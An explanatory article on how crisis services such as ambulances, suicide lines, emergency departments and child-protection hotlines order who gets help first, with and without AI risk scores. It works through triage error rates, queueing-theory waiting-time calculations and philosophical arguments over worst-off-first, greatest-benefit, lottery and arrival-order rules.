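# AI prioritisation of crisis queues and the ethics of ordering who gets help first

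## What a crisis queue is and how it is ordered

A crisis queue is the line of people waiting for urgent help from a service whose staff or vehicles are all busy. Ambulance services, suicide lines, child-protection hotlines and hospital emergency departments all have one at least some of the time, and a person or rule determines who goes next. Triage is the sorting of people by how urgently they need help when a service cannot help them all at once. The sorter tries to judge acuity, meaning how severe and time-critical a person's condition is. The signs of acuity differ between services. A triage nurse considers breathing, blood pressure and the chance of a sudden collapse. *Embracing AI to Save Lives*, from Crisis Text Line, a US charity that counsels people by text message, defines a person as at imminent risk if they want to die, have a specific plan, have the means to carry it out and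 intend to do so within 24 hours.

Queues form because calls arrive unevenly, while staff work in shifts. A service staffed for its average hour is short of counsellors in a busy one, and staffing for the busiest hour would mean paying most of them to sit idle for the rest of the week. At the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, a US network of more than 200 centres that answer calls, texts and web chats, monthly calls rose by 87% and texts by 260% between July 2022 and September 2025, according to GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a review by the auditors who work for the US Congress. The average wait for calls was 31 to 39 seconds, depending on the month, while for texts it ranged from 44 seconds to more than 12 minutes. Officials told the auditors that text conversations last longer than phone calls, which keeps counsellors from the next person, and that some states do not staff local text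 and chat services around the clock. Five of the 11 states and territories interviewed had trouble finding and keeping counsellors.

### Three ways to order the line

The simplest rule is first come, first served. It requires no judgement about anyone and no information except when each person arrived. But a person in immediate danger can wait behind twenty people who are not. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes many chat-based crisis platforms as working this way, with high-risk messages buried under milder ones.

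Fixed priority classes deal with the worst of that. Each person is sorted into one of a few bands, higher bands go first, and arrival order decides within a band. English ambulance services use four, which SECAmb's *Response time targets* sets out for the south-east coast. Category 1 is for immediately life-threatening illness and injury, and crews should reach these patients in seven minutes on average. Category 2 covers emergencies such as strokes, with an average standard of 18 minutes that NHS England has for now relaxed to 30. Crews should reach nine in ten patients within two hours for urgent Category 3 calls, and within three hours for less urgent Category 4 calls. Parallel Parliament's *Ambulance Services* (2026), which reprints a written answer to the UK parliament, gives figures for January 2026 that show how a shortage in such a system delays some categories more than others. Category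 1 missed its average by about a minute. Category 2 patients waited 35 minutes on average, and it took six hours and 38 minutes to reach nine in ten Category 4 patients, more than double the standard.

The remaining method gives each person a number and sorts the list by it. The number is a risk score if a model produces it to estimate how likely a stated bad outcome is for that person. Two callers rarely get exactly the same score, so arrival order has almost no effect on the ranking. A service can also group the scores into classes by moving everyone above a chosen number to the front. Few call-takers could work out a probability for every caller by hand, so services that use scores tend to use software to calculate them.

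### How the four services sort people without AI

Emergency call-takers follow a script to sort calls. In the method Clawson and Dernocoeur describe in *The Principles of Emergency Medical Dispatch*, the call-taker asks key questions and uses the answers to assign one of six levels, which from lowest to highest are Omega, Alpha, Bravo, Charlie, Delta and Echo. All ambulance services use the same level names, but each decides how to respond to each level, so two towns can give the same fall the same code and treat it differently. Because services are short of crews and facing more calls, they also have to decide which codes can safely wait. *Dispatch Categories as Indicators of Out of Hospital Time Critical Interventions* (2024) examines that question using every 911 response from eight ambulance systems over two and a half years. It compares the code from the phone call with what the crew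 then had to do and how the patient fared in the emergency department.

Crisis lines have mostly relied on arrival order. The 988 Lifeline asks people which service they want, then routes calls by the caller's approximate location, texts by area code and chats by zip code. If nobody at a local centre answers a call within about two minutes, or a text or chat within about five, the contact moves to a national backup centre. People who ask for help in Spanish have no such limit on their wait, because the backup centres work only in English. None of these steps depends on how much danger the person is in. A line can also sort people by urgency without AI. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec's Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform* describes an intake form that asks people at risk whether they plan an attempt in the coming minutes or hours. Anyone who answers yes skips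 the remaining questions and joins the queue with a priority rating.

About 94% of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) sets out four questions that a nurse works through in order. The nurse first asks whether the patient needs a lifesaving intervention right now and, if not, whether the situation is high-risk. If it isn't, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resource the patient will need, then checks whether vital signs, such as pulse and oxygen level, are a reason to reconsider the level and perhaps choose a more urgent one.

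| ESI level | What the nurse has found |
|---|---|
| 1 | Needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing |
| 2 | High-risk situation, or confusion, lethargy or disorientation, or severe pain or distress |
| 3 | Stable, and likely to need two or more kinds of resource |
| 4 | Stable, and likely to need one kind |
| 5 | Stable, and likely to need none |

All of a patient's blood tests together count as one resource, blood tests plus a chest X-ray count as two, and tablets or crutches count as none. The bottom three levels therefore sort stable patients mainly by how much work they will require. The ESI sets no waiting times, whereas the Australian, Canadian and Manchester scales attach a time to each level. The association insists that a level should reflect the patient's risk and never how full the department is, because nurses in crowded departments had begun assigning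 levels based on available beds. It dropped two questions from the second step of the fifth edition for that reason.

Child-protection staff first decide whether to investigate or close the case, a choice that the other three services mostly avoid. US agencies received about 4.365 million allegations of maltreatment in the 2024 fiscal year and accepted 47.1% of them for a response, down from 57.6% in 2017, according to the federal data in Child Welfare Monitor's *child maltreatment 2024 did abuse and neglect really decline* (2026). Staff generally turn an allegation away when it does not describe abuse or neglect, gives them too little to act on or belongs with another agency. They consider urgency only after accepting a report. In Wisconsin, an accepted report gets a response time of either 24 hours or five business days, according to the Wisconsin Department of Children and Families' *Wisconsin's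 Child Welfare Process Explained*.

### Where software comes in

Software can enter this work at several points, and the later ones leave less for people to do. In its most limited role, it transcribes or translates a call as the call-taker talks, or detects signs of a specific emergency, such as cardiac arrest, and alerts the call-taker. A survey of 740 emergency-communications professionals in Carey (2026), in *Survey*, estimated that 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI. Respondents wanted it to start with transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

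Software can also score written messages. The system that Swaminathan and colleagues built for a telehealth company flags chat messages that may signal a crisis and sends them to a specialist team, which reads each one before anyone contacts the patient. Staff still read all the other messages as usual. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* estimates how likely a child is to come to harm within two years. Call screeners and their supervisors weigh that score with everything else they know when making a decision about the family. A staff decision that departs from a system's recommendation is called an override.

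Software can order a crisis queue without a person choosing who comes next. When Crisis Text Line started in 2013, it automatically moved any conversation that opened with one of 50 words, including "die" and "cut", to the top of the queue. A trained model later replaced the word list. Some software answers callers itself. An AI call-taker at a 911 centre in Lake County, Indiana, handled more than 35,000 calls within months, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026). New Orleans uses AI more narrowly, to screen some duplicate calls about car crashes when no human call-taker is free, according to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026).

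### Counting the mistakes

Sorting people by urgency can go wrong in two ways. Undertriage gives an urgent case too low a priority, and overtriage gives a non-urgent case too high a priority. Crisis Text Line's word list did both. It sent a texter who wrote "I'm not suicidal, just depressed" to the top of the queue and failed to prioritise one who was walking towards a bridge. Zhang (2026) writes in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* that undertriage delays care for the person who needs it, while overtriage uses up staff and lengthens the wait for others. Human triage is also error-prone. Zhang cites a study of more than five million US emergency visits in which about a third of the high-acuity patients got the wrong Emergency Severity Index (ESI) level.

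Suppose 1,000 people call a crisis service and 100 of them need urgent help. A system flags 85 of the urgent callers and misses 15. It also wrongly flags 90 of the other 900.

| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 85 | 90 | 175 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 810 | 825 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly urgent cases that a system flags, here 85 out of 100, or 85%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are truly urgent, here 85 out of 175, or 49%. The 15 urgent callers who were not flagged are undertriaged, and the 90 flagged callers who were not urgent are overtriaged. Sensitivity matters to urgent callers, while counsellors working down the flagged list notice the positive predictive value, because about half of those conversations are false alarms. Even so, a flagged caller in this example is nearly five times as likely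 to be urgent as the average caller, and about 27 times as likely as one without a flag.

Positive predictive value also depends on how rare urgent cases are. Suppose the same system is used in a service where only 10 callers in 1,000 are urgent, and it still flags 85% of the urgent callers and 10% of the rest. Only eight or nine of its more than 100 flags would be real cases, so its positive predictive value would fall to about 8%.

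When a flag is based on a risk score, someone has also chosen the cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more urgent cases but also flags more non-urgent ones. Swaminathan and colleagues set theirs very low, at an estimated 1% chance of a crisis, and over a month of live messages reached a sensitivity of 98% with a positive predictive value of 66%. A first filter for crisis-related words had already removed about nine in ten messages, which reduced false alarms.

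All of these percentages depend on knowing afterwards who was truly urgent, and often nobody finds out. Developers therefore train the model to predict a proxy outcome, a recorded event that stands in for the harm that matters. For its later model, Crisis Text Line used whether counsellors had marked a conversation as high-risk in a survey afterwards. A counsellor's judgement is a reasonable proxy for danger, but a texter who hid a plan from the counsellor is recorded as low-risk, and a model that gives the next such texter a low score will be counted as correct.

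### Being next, and being in the queue at all

Before a service ranks people, it decides whether they belong in the queue at all. Wisconsin's staff make both decisions on the same report, first whether it meets the legal definition of abuse or neglect and then how soon someone must respond. A mistake about who enters the queue does far more harm than a mistake in ranking. If the invented system ranks callers, the 15 cases it missed wait behind the 175 it flagged but still reach a counsellor. If the service answers only flagged callers, those 15 get no help, and nobody learns of the mistake unless they call again.

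One score can serve either purpose, so it matters which one a service intends. Allegheny County's score mainly affects which cases enter the queue, because screeners use it in deciding whether to open an investigation. A hospital patient at ESI level 5, by contrast, stays in the queue. Some callers in England's Category 4 get advice by phone or a referral to a family doctor or pharmacist, so this lowest class is partly a way out of the ambulance queue. The duplicate screening in New Orleans also affects which reports enter the queue, and the more serious error there would be to mistake a new crash for one already on the list.

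If a queue is long enough, a low rank can also mean getting no help, because people give up waiting. The 988 Lifeline answered about 90% of its calls in September 2025. The rest ended before a counsellor picked up, some because of technical faults and some because the caller changed their mind.

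## What reordering a queue does to waiting times

Moving one caller up a crisis queue makes others wait longer, and queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, lets us calculate how much longer. In the invented service, software flags 175 of every 1,000 callers, catching 85 of the 100 urgent ones and wrongly flagging 90 of the other 900. Suppose the service has one counsellor, who is busy 90% of the time. Suppose also that people call at random moments and talk for 20 minutes on average. Flagged callers go first, in the order they called, and the counsellor finishes each call before starting another.

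### The formulas for two classes of caller

Cobham (1954), in *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems*, worked out how long each class waits on average in a queue of this kind. With two classes, the formulas are:

- Flagged callers: W₁ = R / (1 − ρ₁)
- All other callers: W₂ = R / ((1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ))

W₁ and W₂ are the mean waits. ρ (rho) is the load, the share of the counsellor's time that callers take up, here 0.9. Flagged callers account for 17.5% of the load, so their load, ρ₁, is 0.1575. R is the average time a new caller waits for the contact in progress to end, counted as zero if the counsellor is free.

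R depends on how much contact lengths vary. Queueing theorists often assume an exponential distribution, in which most contacts are fairly short and a few are very long. A contact in progress then has another 20 minutes to run on average, however long it has already lasted. The counsellor is busy 90% of the time, so R is 18 minutes. If every contact lasted exactly 20 minutes, R would be 9 minutes and all the single-counsellor waits in the next table would halve.

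Virtamo's *Priority queues* derives the formulas by adding up everything a caller has to wait for. A flagged caller waits for the contact in progress and for any flagged callers already in line. An unflagged caller waits for everyone already in line and for each flagged person who calls in the meantime. Unflagged callers therefore wait 1/(1 − ρ) times as long as flagged ones, which is ten times as long at 90% load and twice as long at 50%.

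| Mean wait in minutes | Arrival order | Flagged callers first |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged callers (175) | 180 | 21 |
| Callers without a flag (825) | 180 | 214 |
| Urgent callers (100) | 180 | 50 |
| Non-urgent callers (900) | 180 | 194 |
| All callers (1,000) | 180 | 180 |

The average wait for urgent callers combines the 85% who wait 21 minutes and the 15% who wait 214. In *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023) use the same weighting by sensitivity to calculate the average wait for patients with a disease, including those the software misses, when software moves the scans it flags up a radiologist's list. The flag is worth having here because it cuts the average urgent caller's wait by more than two hours, but the 15 urgent callers it misses wait 34 minutes longer than they would have without it.

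### Why the average does not move

The mean wait over all callers is 180 minutes in both columns, and it would be the same with any flag, good or bad. This follows from Kleinrock's conservation law, which states that if each class's mean wait is multiplied by its load, the sum of the results is the same whatever the order of service. Virtamo proves this by tracking the minutes of work waiting in the queue. Each new caller adds the length of their own contact, and the counsellor clears one minute of work per minute, whoever is on the line. Reordering changes neither, so it can't change the sum.

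In the example, all contacts have the same average length, so the law applies directly to the ordinary mean. *Some parametrized dynamic priority policies for 2-class M/G/1 queues* (2018) shows the law geometrically by plotting the mean wait of one class against that of the other, and every possible rule falls on a single straight line. At one end of the example's line, flagged callers always go first and wait 21 minutes on average, while the rest wait 214. At the other end, flagged callers always go last and wait 699 minutes, while the rest wait 70. Because unflagged callers far outnumber flagged ones, each minute taken off their mean wait adds 4.7 minutes to the mean wait of flagged callers.

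The law also shows which groups benefit from reordering. A group's mean wait depends only on how often the software flags its members, and it falls if they are flagged more often than callers overall, here 17.5%. Urgent callers are flagged 85% of the time, so their mean wait falls. Non-urgent callers are flagged 10% of the time and wait 14 minutes longer on average than they would under first come, first served. A group of urgent callers whom the software flagged only 10% of the time would also wait 14 minutes longer on average.

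The more callers the software flags, the longer flagged callers wait. If it flagged half of all callers, the flagged half would wait 33 minutes and the others 327. Cobham advised keeping the high-priority share as small as possible for this reason. Flagged callers would also wait longer if more people learned to exaggerate to get flagged.

Flagging one kind of emergency can also delay patients with another. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, simulated a radiologist reading brain scans. Software that looked only for blocked arteries sped up the reading of those patients' scans but delayed patients with a subdural haemorrhage, a type of bleed inside the skull. The researchers then made the software flag more scans. At 80% load, the time saved peaked when the software wrongly flagged about a fifth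 of the scans that showed no blockage. Up to that point, the bleed patients' extra wait stayed below about 15 minutes. Beyond it, the time saved shrank and the bleed patients' extra wait climbed to about 50 minutes. Adding a second program that looked for subdural bleeds solved that problem, but patients with a different bleed, which neither program looked for, then waited much longer. An evaluation of only the two targeted conditions would have missed this delay.

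### Which caller to take first

A service can shorten its average wait without hiring anyone by taking short contacts first. The conservation law does not rule this out, because it covers only orderings that ignore how long each contact will last. The lecture notes *The M/G/1 priority system* calculate what happens when the server knows every job's length in advance and always takes the shortest. At 90% load, the mean wait falls from 9 times the average job length to 3.2 times, or from 180 minutes to 64 for the invented service. But people with long contacts would wait longer, and someone who needed 100 minutes would wait about 16 hours.

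The cμ rule orders a queue by both harm and contact length. *Scheduling with Service-Time Information* (2021) defines c as the cost of each unit of time that a person waits, and μ (mu) as the service rate, or one divided by the average contact length. The person with the largest product of the two goes first. Suppose one caller suffers five units of harm per minute of waiting and needs 40 minutes, while another suffers one unit per minute and needs five. Taking the short call first makes the more urgent caller wait five minutes and causes 25 units of harm, while the other order causes 40. The rule therefore puts the less urgent caller first. Many triage nurses would find this hard to accept, but it is the right order if the aim is to minimise total harm and harm builds up steadily.

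No service knows c for each caller. It has only a flag or a risk score, so it must use the average harm among callers with the same flag or score. Suppose waiting is 20 times as harmful per minute for urgent callers as for others. Only 49% of flagged callers are urgent, so their average harm is about 10 units per minute, compared with about 1.3 for callers without a flag. Flagged callers should still go first, but waiting harms them about eight times as much on average, not 20. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (Lee, Namkoong and Zeng, 2024) shows that in a busy queue, a scheduler who treats predicted classes as correct makes worse decisions than one who corrects for known error rates in this way. In a simulated content-moderation queue with ten classes of online comment, the paper's corrected rule beat the best of 672 versions of a deep reinforcement learning system.

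They also found that the more accurate of two classifiers can produce the worse queue. For example, the invented service's flag classifies 895 of every 1,000 callers correctly. Software that flagged nobody would classify 900 correctly but help no one.

*Priority Assignment Under Imperfect Information on Customer Type Identities* (Argon and Ziya, 2009) examines how finely a service should rank people when it knows only each person's probability of belonging to the more urgent type. If harm grows in proportion to waiting time, more classes are always better, and a full ranking by probability beats any fixed number of classes. In simulations where harm grows with the square of the wait, however, full ranking did poorly and a simple split into two classes did well. This is probably because full ranking leaves the lowest-scoring people waiting for a very long time, and squaring greatly increases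 the harm from those waits. A service that sorts its whole queue by risk score is therefore assuming that the fifth hour of waiting does no more harm than the first. *Priority Assignment in Waiting-Line Problems Under Conditions of Misclassification* recommends adding a middle group for people whose probability of being urgent is neither high nor low.

### Priority that grows with waiting

Kleinrock also proposed letting each person's priority grow as they wait, faster for urgent classes than for others. The counsellor takes whoever has the highest priority at that moment. Queueing theorists now call this accumulating priority. If harm grows with the square of the wait, the cμ rule becomes the same method, because each further minute then does harm in proportion to the time already waited.

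Suppose unflagged callers gain priority r times as fast as flagged callers. At r = 1 the queue runs in arrival order, and at r = 0 flagged callers always go first. Unflagged callers wait 180 / (1 − ρ₁(1 − r)) minutes on average, and the wait for flagged callers follows from the conservation law.

| Flagged callers gain priority | Flagged | Not flagged | Urgent callers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the same speed (arrival order) | 180 | 180 | 180 |
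| Twice as fast | 107 | 195 | 121 |
| 5 times as fast | 58 | 206 | 80 |
| 10 times as fast | 40 | 210 | 65 |
| Always first | 21 | 214 | 50 |

Accumulating priority looks like a poor trade if judged by mean waits. When flagged callers gain priority five times as fast as the others, the 15 missed urgent callers each wait eight minutes less, and the 85 flagged ones each wait 36 minutes longer. Accumulating priority does protect against the longest waits, but averages don't show this.

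A waiting cap, which raises anyone's priority once they have waited a set time, is a blunter way of doing the same thing. With flagged callers always first, about a third of the other callers in the example would wait more than four hours, so a four-hour cap would affect many people. Each capped caller who goes ahead of a flagged one adds 20 minutes on average to that person's wait. A cap that cut the mean wait of unflagged callers by five minutes would add 24 minutes to the mean wait of flagged callers, more than doubling it. Anyone defending a cap on ethical grounds has to justify that longer wait. *High-Priority Expected Waiting Times in the Delayed Accumulating Priority Queue* (2020) analyses a gentler version, in which priority starts to grow only after a set delay, and uses the conservation law to calculate how much longer the high-priority class waits as a result.

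In *Static vs accumulating priorities in healthcare queues under heavy loads*, Oz, Shneer and Ziedins (2020) prove that when callers gain priority as they wait, every class, including the most urgent, waits longer and longer as load approaches 100%. At 99% load in the example, flagged callers who always go first would wait 24 minutes. If their priority instead grew five times as fast as everyone else's, they would wait about eight hours. A cap on waiting time has the same weakness, because once nearly everyone in line has passed it, callers are answered in arrival order again. Oz and colleagues suggest keeping the lowest class permanently last and letting priority accumulate among the others, or switching to fixed classes when demand surges.

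Accumulating priority can work well in less extreme cases. *Accumulating priority queues versus pure priority queues for managing patients* (2019) reports that it outperformed fixed priority classes in simulations of an emergency department, measured by patients' time to reach a clinician and their total waiting time.

### Callers who hang up, get worse or need someone now

Hardly anyone would hold for three hours on a crisis line. Some callers hang up, which shortens the wait for those who stay, so the minutes in these tables are most useful for comparing one rule with another. Queueing theorists account for hang-ups with the cμ/θ rule, which divides the cμ score by θ (theta), the rate at which people in that class give up. If c covers only the harm of waiting, this gives lower priority to the callers most likely to leave, because their harm is no longer counted once they hang up. A suicide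 line would have to count the hang-up itself as a harm, probably a large one. Even then, the rule is only a good approximation. *Dynamic Scheduling of a Multiclass Queue in the Halfin-Whitt Regime* (2023) found cases where a different order of the low-priority classes beat it by 10% or 20%.

People can also get worse while they wait. Oz and colleagues point out that services with fixed classes often have no automatic way to move such patients up, so patients may have to approach staff themselves. In the formulas, urgency is fixed on arrival, but in practice a score from two hours ago may be wrong. A missed urgent caller waits 214 minutes on average and may deteriorate in that time.

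Interrupting contacts would help flagged callers a great deal. They wait 21 minutes, and 18 of those are spent waiting for the current contact to end, which better ranking can't shorten. If the counsellor could break off immediately and resume later from the same point, flagged callers would wait less than four minutes and everyone else 217 minutes, about four minutes more than before. An ambulance on its way to a sprained ankle can turn round, but a counsellor can't put a suicidal person on hold, and the calculation assumes that the interruption does no harm.

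### When adding staff beats better ranking

Callers wait much less in larger services at the same load, because a new caller needs only one of several counsellors to come free. Cobham also gave a formula for several servers, which holds when contact lengths in all classes follow the same exponential distribution. Virtamo notes that the calculation is much harder when they don't. The next table applies the formula to a service with ten counsellors who are each busy 90% of the time, and shows the effect of hiring one more.

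| Mean wait in minutes | Urgent callers | Non-urgent callers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 counsellors, arrival order | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| 10 counsellors, the invented flag | 3.7 | 14.4 |
| 10 counsellors, a perfect flag | 1.5 | 14.7 |
| 11 counsellors, arrival order | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 11 counsellors, the invented flag | 1.5 | 4.6 |

In a service with no ranking, adding the flag helps urgent callers slightly more than hiring an eleventh counsellor would. Once the flag is in place, hiring that counsellor helps urgent callers as much as a perfect flag would, which no service can buy, and also cuts everyone else's wait by two thirds. The 15 missed callers gain most from the hire, since their wait falls from 16 minutes to five.

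Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, reached a similar conclusion about a different problem, in which an agency can examine only some of the population and wants to find the people in greatest need. This resembles child-protection screening more than a phone queue, because those left out get nothing. In their model, examining slightly more people helps more than slightly improving the predictions under most realistic conditions, and data on hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers showed the same pattern. Better prediction helps more mainly when the existing predictions are almost useless or almost perfect. Costs can also change which option is better, so the researchers advise adding capacity only if the ratio of its cost to the cost of better prediction is below the ratio of their gains.

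Staff time spent on sorting also uses capacity. Sun, Argon and Ziya (2022), in *When to Triage in Service Systems with Hidden Customer Class Identities?*, study when triage is worth doing, given that it takes time and is sometimes wrong. Suppose the lone counsellor in the first example spent one extra minute per call judging its urgency. Load would rise from 90% to 94.5%, and the mean wait, if calls were answered in order of arrival, would rise from 180 minutes to 344. That is a good argument for software, which can score a message without using a counsellor's time.

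Small reductions in workload can likewise shorten waits considerably. *Joint Service Depth and Priority Design in Queueing Systems* (2026) treats the depth of service for each type of customer as a choice to make alongside the order of the queue. Cutting the average contact from 20 minutes to 18 would reduce the mean wait for the lone counsellor from 180 minutes to 77, if the shorter contacts helped callers as much. Sending one caller in ten to another service would instead reduce it to 85 minutes.

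If people call faster than staff can answer, ranking can protect only those at the front. Cobham at first believed that his 1954 formula still held for high-priority classes in that situation, but withdrew the claim in *Priority Assignment—A Correction* (1955). The formula overstates R because it treats the counsellor as busy more than 100% of the time, which is impossible. With R corrected and demand 20% above what the lone counsellor can handle, flagged callers would still wait only about 25 minutes, but the line behind them would grow by about five people in every eight-hour shift.

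## Principles for deciding who gets help first

Every formula for ordering a queue needs a figure for how much waiting harms each person, and that figure can't be derived mathematically. Someone must first decide what makes one person's claim to help stronger than another's. Philosophers and bioethicists have defended several answers, which would put the same callers in different orders. Most of these answers assume that people want to come first, which is usually true of people waiting for an ambulance but often not of families facing a child-protection investigation.

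### One ambulance and three callers

If an ambulance service has one free crew and three people waiting, the two who don't get that crew face a higher risk because they must wait for the next one.

| Caller | Risk of death if delayed | Risk of death if helped now | Reduction | Time waited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 35% | 5 points | 10 minutes |
| B | 20% | 5% | 15 points | 20 minutes |
| C | 1% | 0% | 1 point | 90 minutes |

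A service that helps the worst off first sends the crew to A. One that seeks the greatest expected benefit sends it to B, who gains three times as much as A. One that goes by arrival order sends it to C.

| Rule | Who goes first | Expected deaths per 100 such cases |
|---|---|---|
| Worst off first | A | 56 |
| Greatest expected benefit | B | 46 |
| Arrival order | C | 60 |
| Lottery with equal chances | Any of the three | 54 |

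Even drawing lots leads to fewer deaths here than sending the crew to A. But someone who believes that the person in most danger has the strongest claim to help already knows that this rule leads to more deaths, so the total won't change their mind.

Better prediction would not end the disagreement, which arises even when every probability in the table is taken to be exactly right. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) argue in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* that no medical criterion for allocation is free of values. A service can learn from medical facts how likely B is to survive, but not how much that should count against A's greater danger.

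Most risk scores also contain less information than the table. They give only each person's chance of a bad outcome, and a service that sorts its list by that number sends the crew to A. The service is then following the principle of worst off first, perhaps without anyone having chosen it. To put B first, it would also need to estimate how much sending help would reduce each person's risk. That is harder to learn from records, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient with a faster or slower crew.

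### Worst off first

Prioritarianism is the philosophical term for giving priority to the worst off. It appeals strongly to intuition in an emergency, and Persad and colleagues connect this appeal with the "rule of rescue", the feeling that we must try to save someone who is about to die. They note that the sickest person is often also the worst off overall, since healthier people may recover without help.

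The main objection to helping the sickest first is that the rule ignores whether help works. Taken strictly, it would send the crew to the person at highest risk even if that cut their risk by only a tenth of a point. Persad and colleagues also reject the rule for transplants, but their reason is that a patient whose liver is failing slowly may be healthier than another patient today and just as sick next year, after the other patient has received the available liver. They accept that helping the sickest first makes sense when a shortage is temporary, because the service can save the sickest person now and the others later.

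The ambulance shortage is temporary in that B will get a crew eventually, but B's risk of death rises from 5% to 20% during the wait, and a later ambulance can't undo that. If B's risk stayed at 5% however long the wait, sending the crew to A would not harm B. Helping the worst off first is therefore easiest to defend when the others can safely wait, but a list sorted by risk doesn't show whether they can.

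A milder version gives extra weight to the worst off instead of absolute priority. In this case, the crew goes to A only if a percentage point of survival chance for A counts more than three times as much as one for B. Many people would accept a weight of one and a half or two, which would send the crew to B.

### Greatest benefit

The argument for greatest benefit is that it counts everyone's survival equally and saves as many lives as possible. Its weakness is that people whom the service can help only a little always come last. A may be dying of a condition that no crew can treat well, and on a busy night A would wait behind many people like B.

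Its supporters also have to decide whether to count lives or years of life. Suppose A is 25 and would live another 50 years, and B is 85 and would live another five. Sending the crew to A saves an expected 2.5 years of life, and sending it to B saves 0.75. Supporters would therefore send the crew to A if they counted years, but to B if they counted lives. Persad and colleagues consider both measures relevant but neither sufficient. They say it is unclear whether a doctor should save one 20-year-old with 60 years to live or three 70-year-olds with ten years each.

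Saving the most lives can also conflict with helping the person who would gain most. Suppose a fourth caller would gain 20 points but needs the crew for two hours, while B and another caller like B need an hour each. Going to the fourth caller first gives the largest benefit to any one person, but using the two hours for the other two saves more lives on average, because they gain 30 points between them. The cμ rule favours short contacts, so it would also put those two first.

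### Whether the numbers should count

Most people assume that a rescuer who can't save everyone should save as many as possible. The philosopher John Taurek denied it. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagines someone who owns a life-saving drug that six people need. One of them, David, needs all of it to survive, while the other five need only a fifth each. The owner has made no promise to any of them. Taurek gives several arguments that the owner has no duty to save the five, one of which starts from David's own position:

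1. If the drug belonged to David, he would do nothing wrong by using it to save himself.
2. What David may do for himself, another owner with no special obligations may do for David.
3. So the owner has no duty to give the drug to the five.

Another denies that the deaths of the five would be a worse outcome:

1. A duty to save the five would have to rest on five deaths being worse than one.
2. An outcome is worse only for somebody, and each of the five loses one life, which is no greater a loss because four others die too.
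3. Nobody would lose more than David would, so the number of deaths creates no duty.

Taurek would toss a coin to decide between saving one person and saving five, which gives all six a 50% chance, and he would do the same if the choice were between one person and fifty.

Derek Parfit replied to these arguments a year later in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978). He accepts that David may save himself but holds that this permission doesn't pass to anyone else, because it depends on the life being David's own. Parfit expects few people to accept one consequence of Taurek's view, that a bystander who could save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm, without giving anything up, would do nothing wrong by saving the arm. He also rejects the claim that losses in different lives don't add up. Fifty headaches in one person's life can involve more suffering than a single migraine, and there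 is about as much suffering when fifty people have one headache each. Parfit concludes that saving the larger group does treat people equally: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

In *Saving People and Flipping Coins*, Bradley argues against tossing a coin to decide whom to save. In his example, the Joker splits three hostages at random into a pair and a single hostage, and Batman can save only one group. Batman believes in equal chances, so he tosses a fair coin, which gives each hostage a 50% chance of survival. A policy of always saving the pair would give each of them a two in three chance before the split, so all three would prefer it.

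Taurek accepts reasoning of this kind for public services. A Coast Guard captain who has one ship and people to rescue at both ends of an island should probably go to the larger group, because the ship belongs to all the islanders. They didn't know in advance where they would be in a disaster, so they could all have agreed to a policy that gave each of them the best chance. An ambulance service is in much the same position. If residents are equally likely to end up as A, B or C, their average risk of death is about 15% when the crew goes to B, 19% when it goes to A and 20% when it goes to C.

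That justification weakens when people know in advance which group they will be in. In Taurek's example, a minority live at the southern end of the island and can see that the ship will always go north. They could fairly ask for a smaller share of the cost or for something else in return. Residents of a remote village and people with an illness that emergency crews can do little for could make a similar complaint about an ambulance service that always maximises benefit.

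### Lotteries

A lottery is quick, needs almost no information and is hard to corrupt, but it ignores every difference between people. Persad and colleagues think it wrong to choose at random between someone who would gain 40 years of life and someone who would gain four months.

The philosopher John Broome gives the best-known account of why random choice can be fair. *Selecting people randomly* (Broome, 1984) argued that utilitarianism can't explain this, and *Fairness* (Broome, 1990) set out a fuller theory, which Piller explains and defends in *Treating Broome Fairly*. Broome defines a claim as a reason for giving a person something that is a duty owed to that person. Fairness requires a service to treat equal claims equally. If two people have equal claims to one indivisible thing, giving it to neither is perfectly fair but helps nobody. A lottery is the next best option because it at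 least gives them equal chances.

But Broome treats fairness as one consideration among several, which a large enough benefit can outweigh. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) considers a choice between saving five people and saving one. He argues that tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but that the rescuer should save the five without tossing one because the greater good overrides fairness. Taurek, by contrast, thinks the numbers give the rescuer no reason to save the five.

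When claims differ in strength, Broome's theory calls for a weighted lottery in which each person's chance is proportional to the strength of their claim. Sharadin (2016) defends this idea in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*. If the strength of a claim to the ambulance depends on how much a person would gain, A gets a 24% chance, B 71% and C 5%, and about 49 people die in every 100 such cases. If it depends on the danger a person is in, A gets 66%, B 33% and C 2%, and about 53 die. The theory doesn't specify which weights to use. As Piller explains, people must first decide what the claims are to, such as medical attention or a reasonably long life. Either lottery also leads to more deaths than sending the crew to B, and the service would have to tell some families that their relative had lost a random draw.

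### Arrival order

John and Millum (2020) argue in *First Come, First Served?* that waiting longer does not in itself give a person a stronger claim to be helped first. Shoppers resent someone with two items who pushes in front of them, but they don't mind the same person using an express checkout, even though in both cases that person is served before people who arrived earlier. The shoppers object to someone breaking a rule that the others were following. A queue also creates no claim if people form it before anyone has set a rule. If frightened people line up outside a clinic before the government has decided who should get a scarce drug, the government doesn't have to serve them in that order.

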